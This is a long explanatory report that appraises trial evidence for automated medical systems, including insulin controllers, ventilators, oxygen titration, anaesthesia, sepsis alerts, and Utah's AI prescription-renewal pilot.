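An increase of eleven percentage points is about 2.6 more hours in range each day. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials of Control-IQ and found nearly the same gain, 11.75 points. In the original trial, the largest difference came at 5 a.m., when the typical patient was in range 89% of the time with the controller and 62% without it. The algorithm targets lower glucose in the second half of the night, when there are no meals or exercise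 to disrupt control. The controller reduced high readings without causing more low ones, and time below 70 mg/dL fell by 13 minutes a day.

Severe hypoglycaemia, in which the person needs help from someone else, is too rare for these trials to measure well. The rates in the bionic pancreas trial correspond to roughly ten events in the automated group and three in a control group half the size. Chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.39), but the trial cannot rule out a real increase. The trial does show that a device could improve either time in range or severe hypoglycaemia without improving the other.

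The control group in the bionic pancreas trial was also harder to improve on, because about 30% of it already used a hybrid system. When the investigators excluded people who had used one before the trial, the benefit was larger. But 9% of the people given the bionic pancreas stopped using it before the trial ended. NIH's *Bionic pancreas improves type 1 diabetes management* reports that the most common adverse event was high glucose caused by problems with the pump equipment, which a better dosing algorithm could not have prevented.

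In March 2019, during the Control-IQ trial, investigators found a software error that could wrongly stop insulin for several hours or give an unneeded bolus when delivery restarted. They suspended automatic control for 33 patients for up to four weeks, until an update was ready. No serious harm followed. Brown and colleagues kept those weeks in the analysis, so the 11-point gain includes time when the controller was off. Reporting results only for the hours when a device works would make it look better than it is.

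### Removing the meal announcement

A hybrid insulin system still depends on someone remembering to announce meals. If they forget, the controller detects the meal only when glucose starts to rise, and insulin then takes longer to act than the food does.

In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) measured how much time in range people lose when they stop announcing meals. They put 73 adults with type 1 diabetes on the same open-source system for 12 weeks, then told half of them to stop announcing meals. Time in range at the end was 66% in that group and 69% in the group that continued. After adjustment, the difference was 2.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 1.7. The loss is probably small, but it could be as much as an hour and a half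 a day.

Another trial compared full automation with participants' usual devices, either hybrid systems or pumps without automation. Participants used the fully automated system for five supervised days and a week at home, according to Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* Time in range rose by 6 percentage points, mostly because glucose was lower at night. Exercise was harder to handle. In 82 supervised sessions, glucose fell below 70 mg/dL 16 times and participants had to stop and take sugar, though it never fell below 54. Some participants felt they had lost control and flexibility. The trial was small, with a planned enrolment of 36, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Fully Closed Loop At Home (FCL@Home)*.

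Developers are also putting learned models into these systems. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a pilot in which six adults each spent a week using a neural network small enough to run on existing hardware. A pilot of this size can reveal a gross fault, but six person-weeks is too little to estimate the rate of rare, serious errors.

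Companies are moving ahead with fully automated insulin delivery without waiting for long trials. Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature* reports that a mode that does not require users to announce meals received European CE marking for type 1 diabetes in January 2026. In type 2 diabetes, MedTech Dive reports that 24 people spent 24% more time in range with Insulet's fully automated system than with injections. A larger randomised trial, with up to 350 adults, has begun enrolling, according to Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D*. Full automation may suit type 2 diabetes better because the patient's own insulin offsets some of the controller's errors.

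### Why time in range probably matters in diabetes

None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether patients kept their sight or kidney function. Sarah Post, a Harvard physician, noted that the type 2 trial measured no clinical outcomes. The argument that patients benefit depends on older evidence about glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months.

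The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (1993) assigned 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes to intensive or conventional insulin treatment for an average of 6.5 years. HbA1c was about 7% with intensive treatment and 9% with conventional treatment. Among people who had no eye disease at the start, intensive treatment cut the risk of developing it by 76%. Intensive treatment also roughly tripled the rate of severe hypoglycaemia.

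Automated delivery lowered HbA1c by 0.3 percentage points in the Control-IQ trial, 0.5 in the bionic pancreas trial and 0.6 in the type 2 trial. If the relation between HbA1c and complications holds for these smaller changes, patients who keep using the devices for years should have fewer complications. This inference is reasonable because a randomised trial had already shown that reaching the target benefits patients. In hospital medicine, engineers have often built machines to hold a target before such evidence existed.

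### Precise control of the wrong target

Critically ill patients often have high blood glucose even if they do not have diabetes. In 2001 Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues in Leuven reported a trial of 1,548 surgical patients, most of them recovering from heart surgery. Giving insulin with the aim of keeping blood glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL, about a healthy person's fasting level, reduced deaths in intensive care from 8.0% to 4.6%. Many hospitals adopted the target.

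NICE-SUGAR (2009) tested tight glucose control in 6,104 patients at hospitals in several countries. One group had a target of 81 to 108 mg/dL, and the other received insulin only to keep glucose at 180 or below. The tighter target lowered glucose, but 27.5% of that group died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of the other. That is about one extra death for every 38 patients given the tighter target. Severe hypoglycaemia (40 mg/dL or less) occurred in 6.8% of the tighter-target group and 0.5% of the other.

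If hypoglycaemia caused the extra deaths, a machine that reached the same target without it might still save lives. TGC-fast (2023) came close to testing this in 9,230 intensive-care patients in Belgium. Software calculated the insulin dose for the tight-control group, and nurses carried out its advice. The software controlled glucose well, with a median morning level of 107 mg/dL, compared with 140 under a liberal policy that gave insulin only above 215. Severe hypoglycaemia was rare in both groups, at 1.0% with tight control and 0.7% with the liberal policy.

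Patients in both groups spent the same time in intensive care, and 10.5% died within 90 days with tight control against 10.1% without it. The tight-control group showed signs of less kidney and liver injury, but these were secondary results. Accurate control had removed most of the harm seen in NICE-SUGAR without improving survival. The Leuven trial may have differed because its patients received early intravenous feeding, which raises glucose, whereas doctors in TGC-fast withheld it for the first week. The benefit of a glucose target can therefore depend on the patient's other treatment, and a controller that reads only glucose cannot detect when that treatment changes.

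### A ventilator that sets itself

INTELLiVENT-ASV is a ventilator mode that adjusts both how much air a patient gets and how much oxygen is in it. Arnal, Garnero and colleagues (2012) describe the signals it uses in *Use of a fully closed-loop ventilation mode in long-term ventilated ICU patients*. If the patient isn't starting any breaths, the machine sets the volume of air per minute from the carbon dioxide in exhaled air. If they are, it uses their breathing rate. It sets the oxygen using readings from a pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through a finger.

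The ACTiVE trial compared this mode with conventional ventilation at seven intensive-care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Its main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days in the first 28 on which a patient was alive and off the ventilator. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports a median of 16.7 days for the 602 patients in the automated group and 16.3 for the 599 in the conventional group. Chance could explain the difference. Death rates were also similar, as was the time survivors spent on the ventilator.

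The machine nevertheless ventilated patients better by the trial's measure of quality. Patients on automated ventilation had fewer severe shortages of oxygen and build-ups of carbon dioxide, and fewer of them needed rescue treatments such as being turned face down. These last differences were no longer statistically significant once the investigators allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

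The result was disappointing after an earlier meta-analysis had found shorter ventilation with closed-loop systems, although NEJM Clinician notes that most of the studies in that analysis were small or came from units with variable practices. In ACTiVE, both groups followed the same protocols for sedation and for weaning (taking a patient off the ventilator), and these decisions strongly affect how long a patient is ventilated. Automation may therefore help more in a hospital without such protocols, but written protocols might produce the same gain there without a new ventilator.

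ACTiVE can still support the use of the device, because a hospital that is short of staff may want a machine that does as well as a careful team. But the investigators had set out to show that the machine would do better. The study protocol, *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation*, states the hypothesis that automation would shorten time on the ventilator.

### Automated oxygen for preterm infants and adults

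Babies born very early need extra oxygen, but the safe range is narrow. Too little can injure the brain and bowel, and too much can damage the lungs and developing retina. Nurses adjust the oxygen many times a day, and an automatic controller can do this using readings from a pulse oximeter. *Reducing Brain Injury of Preterm Infants in the Delivery Room* describes a trial in which 34 infants spent 24 hours with automatic control and 24 hours without it. Oxygen saturation was in range 71.2% of the time with the controller and 61.4% with staff alone.

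The FiO2-C trial, reported in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, 2026), tested whether automatic oxygen control protects infants. It enrolled 1,082 infants born before 28 weeks of gestation at 32 units in Europe and China. Death or a serious complication of the eyes, lungs or bowel occurred in 39% of those with automatic control and 41% of those without it. In both groups, 9% of infants died.

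Poor recruitment had stopped the trial at less than half its planned size. The confidence interval for the main result runs from about ten fewer affected infants per 100 to about five more, so a useful benefit remains possible. Longer follow-up may add evidence, since *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial* lists death or impaired development at two years as a second main outcome. *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring* cites one unit that found no difference in development at two years between infants treated before and after it introduced automatic oxygen control, but a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

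Franz and colleagues conclude that long-term use of automatic control to reduce staff workload might be considered safe. They also report four serious incidents involving the software, none of which appeared to hurt an infant, and advise hospitals to test the algorithms before routine use.

The choice of oxygen range may matter more than how reliably a machine keeps infants within it. The NeOProM collaboration (2018) pooled five trials in which nearly 5,000 preterm infants were assigned a target oxygen saturation of either 85–89% or 91–95%. With the lower target, fewer infants needed treatment for eye disease (10.9% against 14.9%), but more died (19.9% against 17.1%). An automatic controller set to the lower range would presumably have kept infants in it more reliably, including those harmed by that range.

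The newest evidence in adults comes from SAVE-O2 AI, a trial of 300 patients at four US hospitals. The device is a conventional feedback controller that follows trends in oxygen saturation, despite the "AI" in the trial's name. Douin reports in *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults* that patients spent 85% of the time in the target range of 90–96% with the device and 63% with usual care. Most of the improvement came from giving less excess oxygen. Time above the range fell from 29% to 9%, while time below 88% fell only from 3.6% to 2.0%.

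The comparison favours the machine because it is always at the bedside. Staff on general wards typically checked oxygen every four to eight hours, according to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials. The website found no demonstrated benefit for patients. Respiratory failure occurred in 14 people with the device and 11 without it, and four people with the device and five without it died, far too few to show whether the device affects either outcome. Kelley (2026), in *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients*, a university news article, says that the system reduced clinicians' workload, but also that the researchers have yet to study changes in workload. The trial result it reports is fewer manual adjustments.

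Every patient wore two oximeters. The device improved time in range by 28 percentage points when measured by the oximeter that controlled it, but by only 14 when measured by the hospital's. An independent sensor gives a fairer test because a feedback controller brings its own sensor's reading to the target, including any error in that reading. If the sensor reads two points too high, the controller can hold the display at 93% while the true saturation is 91%. In one sleeping patient, a poor signal made the device raise oxygen to its maximum of 15 litres a minute, and the patient later had a nosebleed. The investigators then required humidified oxygen at high flows.

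### Anaesthesia and blood-pressure drugs

A closed-loop anaesthesia system usually reads the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 calculated from the brain's electrical activity. Anaesthetists commonly aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. The controller adjusts the infusion of propofol, which keeps the patient unconscious, and in some systems also remifentanil, an opioid painkiller. In a French multicentre trial published by Ngai Liu and colleagues in 2011, a controller for both drugs kept the index between 40 and 60 for 82% of the time, compared with 71% for anaesthetists.

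Few trials have been large enough to show whether patients do better when a machine keeps anaesthesia closer to its target depth. The Balanced trial (2019) suggests that any survival benefit may be modest. It assigned 6,644 older patients to lighter or deeper anaesthesia, with targets of 50 and 35 on the bispectral index, which is calculated from brain activity. Within a year, 6.5% of the lighter group and 7.2% of the deeper group had died, a difference that chance could explain. The 15-point gap between targets made no clear difference to survival, so smaller swings around a target are unlikely to make a large one. Better control could still prevent awareness during surgery or help patients wake sooner.

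In a 2020 trial of 90 patients aged 60 or over, Alexandre Joosten and colleagues used three controllers at once, for anaesthesia, fluids and ventilation. A week after surgery, patients in the automated group did slightly better on a test of thinking and memory. The finding needs to be confirmed in a larger trial. Because all three controllers ran together, the trial also cannot show which of them helped.

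Closed-loop control of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, has produced some of the largest gains in keeping patients within target. Vasopressors act within a minute or two, which makes feedback control much easier than with insulin. In a second trial by Joosten's group (2021), with 38 patients, a computer controlled noradrenaline and advised on fluids during major surgery. The trial was too small to detect a difference in survival, but blood pressure was more than 10% below the patient's normal level for 1.2% of the operation with the computer, compared with 21.5% without it. Olivier Desebbe and colleagues (2022) found a similar result in 40 patients after heart surgery, with low pressure for 1.4% of the time with the computer and 12.5% without it.

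Larger trials without automation have produced mixed evidence on whether blood-pressure targets improve outcomes. INPRESS (2017) found that keeping blood pressure close to each patient's normal level reduced organ failure after surgery from 51.7% to 38.1% in 292 high-risk patients. POISE-3 (2023) compared a strategy to avoid low pressure with one to avoid high pressure in 7,490 patients, and major vascular complications occurred in 13.9% and 14.0% respectively. The trials differed in targets, patients and methods, so a closed-loop device might help high-risk patients with individual targets but do little for most others.

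### Why Sedasys failed

Sedasys was a machine that sedated patients with propofol during colonoscopy and examinations of the upper gut. Its maker, a Johnson & Johnson company, designed it so that a doctor and nurse without anaesthesia training could give propofol, which US hospitals usually left to anaesthesia staff.

The machine monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rhythm and blood pressure. It also checked consciousness by prompting the patient, through an earpiece and a vibrating handset, to squeeze the handset. If the patient stopped responding or showed signs of trouble breathing, the machine reduced or stopped the propofol, gave more oxygen and prompted the patient to breathe deeply. The doctor chose the infusion rate, and the machine could lower it without approval but could not raise it above the doctor's setting. It had more freedom to lower the rate than to raise it because too much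 sedation can stop breathing, while too little causes discomfort.

In the main randomised trial, 1,000 patients had either Sedasys or the standard combination of a sedative and an opioid given by the endoscopy team. Those with Sedasys had less severe falls in oxygen and recovered faster. This was a benefit that patients could notice, and many closed-loop devices have no randomised trial showing one.

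The FDA's advisers voted in favour of approval, but the agency refused it in 2010 because it was concerned about people without anaesthesia training giving propofol. The company appealed, and the agency approved the machine in 2013. Hospitals could use it only for minimal to moderate sedation in relatively healthy adults, and an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available.

Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016, citing weak sales. It was not responding to a safety recall. The restrictions meant that a hospital still needed anaesthesia staff nearby, which reduced the savings. Many endoscopists had also become used to deeper sedation, which an anaesthetist could provide and Sedasys could not. Anaesthetists' professional societies had opposed the machine for years. The trial had compared Sedasys with an older kind of sedation, but many US hospitals were choosing between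 the machine and an anaesthetist.

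## Studies and pilots of AI that diagnoses, warns or prescribes

A pacemaker or an insulin pump reads one or two signals and applies a rule. Developers are now using machine-learning models for more open-ended judgements, such as whether a photograph shows eye disease, whether a patient is developing sepsis, or whether someone should stay on a drug. Few of these models act on their own. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to sort 8,532 registered trials of medical AI. Only 184, about 2%, tested systems that could change treatment without a person reviewing each decision, and about two-thirds of those trials involved glucose control.

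Hardly any of the newer decisions need an answer within seconds.

| Decision | Time in which an answer is useful | Who takes the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Weeks | Software diagnoses, a specialist treats |
| Warning of sepsis | Minutes to hours | Doctor |
| Fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis | Minutes to hours | Doctor |
| Adjusting a daily insulin injection | Days | Patient, on the software's instruction |
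| Renewing a long-term prescription | Days, if the patient asks in time | Doctor at first, software later |

Rokach describes a registered trial in which a machine-learning program adjusts sedation from moment to moment during surgical abortions, with no anaesthetist involved in the dosing.

### A diagnosis with nobody reading the image

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, often without early symptoms, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to diagnose this damage without a clinician interpreting the image. Clinic staff photograph both eyes. The software checks the quality of the pictures, prompts staff to retake them if necessary, and then recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

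Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the pivotal study in 2018. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye damage at ten primary-care sites in the US. Ordinary clinic staff with a few hours of training operated the cameras. For comparison, experienced photographers took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, and specialists at an independent centre graded them. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild eye disease.

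| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease |
|---|---|---|
| **Software refers** | 173 | 65 |
| **Software says test again in a year** | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity was 87% and specificity 90%, above the goals of 85% and 82.5%, although the margin of error for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%. About 73% of the referrals were correct. In a clinic where only 10% of patients had the disease, the same error rates would make about half of the referrals needless. A needless referral means little more than an extra appointment for the patient, but a missed case is more serious because the patient may wait a year for the next test.

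This is stronger evidence than most medical AI has. The investigators tested the finished software on new patients, in the setting where clinics would use it, and compared its results with a better examination than the one the software relied on. But they measured accuracy and did not follow patients to see whether they kept their sight.

In a later trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) tested whether automated diagnosis gets more people examined. They randomised 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye examination during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group had the examination, compared with 22% of the second group within six months. The first figure is partly a result of the design, since those patients were already in the clinic. Even with a prompt diagnosis, only 16 of the 25 patients with a positive result went on to see a specialist.

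### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis is harder to recognise than eye disease because no single test defines it and the patient's condition changes by the hour. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, included a sepsis prediction model in its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis.

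At the alert threshold studied, Epic's sepsis model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

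Timing explains some of the gap. A model that uses the whole record can detect signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found that Epic's model did little better than chance when they counted only the scores it gave before doctors had recognised sepsis. A validation study may count an alert as a success even if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics, when it is too late to help the patient.

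TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University, did better in a prospective study. When it flags a patient, a clinician opens a page showing the reasons and confirms or dismisses the alert. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) followed its use at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

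The hospitals and the definitions of sepsis differed, so the two results do not show that TREWS is the better detector by any particular margin. The TREWS study compared quick responses with slow ones and had no group of patients treated without the system. Clinicians may respond more quickly when sepsis is obvious, or when the ward is quiet and care is better in other ways too. Several of the researchers also had a financial interest in the company that sells the system.

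Randomised evidence came in 2025 from the SCREEN trial. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues switched on electronic sepsis alerts in 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia, in random order, and followed about 60,000 patients. The adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. The software used a fixed rule rather than a learned model. It raised an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

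Sarah Rossetti and colleagues (2025) tested CONCERN, a machine-learning model that predicts general deterioration from how nurses keep records, such as how often they take extra measurements. The trial randomised 74 hospital units and covered about 61,000 stays. Where staff could see the score, the risk of death was 36% lower and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more frequent, presumably because staff acted on the warnings. A reduction in deaths of that size from a risk score alone would be remarkable, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

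SCREEN suggests that a simple rule can help if staff respond to it. Judging by Michigan's experience, a complicated model may not help. In all of these studies, a clinician decided what to do about the alert, so none of them tested software that orders antibiotics by itself. About one in eight of the Epic model's alerts was correct, so ordering antibiotics automatically for each alert would have led to many needless courses.

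### Learning doses from old records

The AI Clinician chooses doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues (2018) trained it on the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and grouped patients into 750 states by their vital signs, blood tests and other measurements. For each block, the program could choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. It received a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if not, and worked backwards from those outcomes to estimate the best dose in each state. This method, reinforcement learning, usually involves trial and error, but here the program learned only from treatment that doctors had already given.

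The team then tested its policy on about 79,000 admissions from other US hospitals. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the program recommended. On average, the program recommended less fluid than the doctors gave and recommended vasopressors for more patients.

That pattern does not show that the recommended doses are better, because some of the doctors' reasons for choosing a dose are missing from the record. In the invented example below, a high dose prevents ten deaths per 100 patients among both the very ill and the less ill.

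| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 10 of 20 die (50%) |
| Less ill | 2 of 20 die (10%) | 16 of 80 die (20%) |
| All patients | 34 of 100 die (34%) | 26 of 100 die (26%) |

If the record does not show which patients were very ill, a program has only the last row to learn from, and that row makes the high dose look deadly. Statisticians can correct for illness that someone measured, but not for a sign that a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down, such as mottled skin.

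Even a complete record has no outcomes for a dose that doctors never gave to patients in a certain state, so any value the program assigns to that dose is an extrapolation from other patients. Komorowski's team reduced this extrapolation by limiting the program to doses that doctors had used reasonably often, but that also limits its ability to find better ones.

Even fewer patients match the program's recommendations over a sequence of doses. Suppose doctors give the recommended dose in 60% of four-hour blocks, independently of the earlier blocks. Three days contain 18 blocks, so the chance that a patient received the recommended dose in every one is 0.6^18, or about one in 10,000. Out of 17,000 patients, fewer than two would have received every recommended dose. Researchers can give more statistical weight to the patients whose treatment came closest, but the estimate then depends on a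 handful of people.

A 2025 study in *JAMA* by Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues examined a narrower question, when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor in septic shock. Their learned rule would have started it in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. Among more than 10,000 patients at other hospitals, treatment that matched the rule was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital. Because the rule covers only one drug and its starting time, far more patients' treatment matches it than would match a broader rule, but doctors' unrecorded reasons for their choices can still distort the comparison. An earlier randomised trial of vasopressin, VASST (2008), found no clear difference in deaths, although it did not test the rule's timing. A trial that randomised patients to the rule or to usual care would settle whether the rule reduces deaths.

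### An insulin dose by conversation

A developer can limit the AI to conversation so that it doesn't have to learn doses. In UpDoc's insulin software, the AI reportedly talks to the patient, while a fixed protocol of rules that a clinician has approved determines the dose.

Suppose the protocol adds two units to a daily injection every three days until the morning glucose is below 130 mg/dL, and cuts the dose by 10% after any reading under 70. A patient on 20 units reports 162, 155 and 158, so the software raises her dose to 22. Engineers can check every path through such a protocol, as they can with a pacemaker's rules. But if the software transcribes "one fifteen" as "one fifty", the protocol will calculate the wrong dose even though it follows its rules correctly. Reading the number back to the patient would catch many such errors, and a cap on each increase limits the harm from the rest.

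Ashwin Nayak and colleagues at Stanford (2023) tested a voice assistant on a smart speaker that adjusted insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. The trial had 32 participants. After eight weeks, 81% of those who used the assistant had reached their glucose goal, compared with 25% of those under usual care. Much of the advantage probably came from the assistant's ability to adjust the dose every few days, when a clinic appointment may be months away. The trial was far too small to measure severe hypoglycaemia.

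### How Utah's prescription pilot works

In January 2026 Utah announced that the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system legally takes part in renewal decisions. Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials suspend certain laws for a company during a trial, including the law that reserves prescribing for licensed professionals.

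The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the procedure for renewing a prescription. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the prescription label or pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the software asks whether the drug is working and about any side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

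The software cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list had 192 drugs, including antidepressants, statins and anticoagulants. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor.

Human review shrinks in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal after the software has sent it.
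- After that, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

The software is decision support in the first phase. From the second phase on, its action counts as automated because the patient may have the pills before a doctor looks at the case.

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, instead gives the threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs average little more than one patient per drug, and most of them would be taking the common drugs. The agreement also lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass marks. The state has since said that the software must show consistent safety before each new phase.

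If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250) at the usual 95% confidence, or 120 dangerous renewals in every 10,000. If they found none among 1,250 patients, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%.

The later sampling is better at measuring common problems than at catching rare ones. If the software renewed 2,000 prescriptions in a month and two were dangerous, a 10% sample would have a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

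Doctronic had little direct evidence before the launch. Its proposal to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis agreed in 81%. The company's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so the study provides little evidence of how well the system can decide whether someone should continue a blood-pressure drug for another three months.

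### The first results

The state has published results from the pilot's first five months, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

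| | Doctor wanted more information or agreed with escalation | Doctor thought renewal was fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Software recommends renewal** | 65 | 655 |
| **Software escalates** | 193 | 87 |

If the doctors were right, about 258 of the 1,000 requests needed a doctor's attention and the software identified 193 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. Its specificity was 88%. The headline figure of 91% obscures the lower sensitivity because most requests were straightforward. Without review, the software would have sent out 65 renewals per 1,000 requests that a doctor wanted to look into further.

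Few of those 65 would necessarily have hurt anyone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. The company, Doctronic, rated the disagreements up to then itself and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctors were approving every renewal, so the absence of incidents reflects the software and the doctors together. Outside testers found potential vulnerabilities when they tried to mislead the system. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

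### Could the reviewers see what was missing?

The doctors based their judgement on the information the AI had gathered. Such a review can reveal faulty reasoning, such as renewing a prescription despite a side effect the patient had mentioned. It can also reveal an obvious gap, which is presumably why some doctors asked for laboratory results. But it is unlikely to reveal a fact that neither the patient nor the database supplied.

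A man who takes metformin for diabetes might develop kidney disease after his last prescription and not mention it because he doesn't know that it matters. Surescripts records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, so it contains no kidney tests. The software would recommend renewal, the doctor would see no sign of trouble in the summary and agree, and the case would count toward the 91% agreement rate. That rate would be the same whether 20 patients in every 1,000 had a hidden problem like this or none did. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, could also make reviewers less likely to ask about problems missing from the summary.

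The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the pilot's data may lack information that a full health record may contain, including laboratory trends, blood pressure, new diagnoses, reactions to drugs, and notes showing that another doctor has stopped or changed a medicine. The office concedes that such information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

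Officials argue that ordinary renewals often rest on no more information than this. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone, and doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. Officials also argue that the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list does not fully support this, because it includes metformin and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The same memorandum describes kidney function as relevant to metformin and mentions thyroid tests among the results that a full record could supply.

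The office considered requiring access to the full record, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage it, or offer a free video appointment, and record why patients decline. It reasoned that a strict rule would exclude people with no regular doctor, who may have the most to gain. It proposed tighter rules for some drugs. It would remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. Patients on certain anticoagulants would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any positive answer would send the case to a doctor.

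A fairer test of the software would have a different doctor read the full record and interview the patient, for a random sample of requests, before seeing the AI's summary. Comparing the doctor's history with the AI's would show how often the software missed something important and how often ordinary reviewers miss it. The state's defence depends on that comparison.

### The medical board's objection

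Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that they learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that other medical professionals had vetted it before the launch and that the board's role was advisory, and they invited its members to review the data. This reply addresses the concern about immediate danger better than the concern about later phases, which were the reason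 for running a pilot. The board later ratified its letter unanimously, according to minutes from the State of Utah.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also supported suspension in May, and the American College of Physicians (2026) called for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight in June. Michelle Mello of Stanford had raised further objections in March, before the board's letter. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises them as little evidence from before the launch, no plan for an independent evaluation, and uncertainty over who is responsible for errors. Patients might also lose a reason to see a doctor, since many doctors use an expiring prescription to bring people in for a check-up.

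Doctronic's terms of service said that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In the memorandum, the state proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Doctronic had separately taken out malpractice insurance covering the AI system, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

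In early July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to automate the process fully soon (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). By November, the state had continued the pilot and dropped two drugs from its list (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026).

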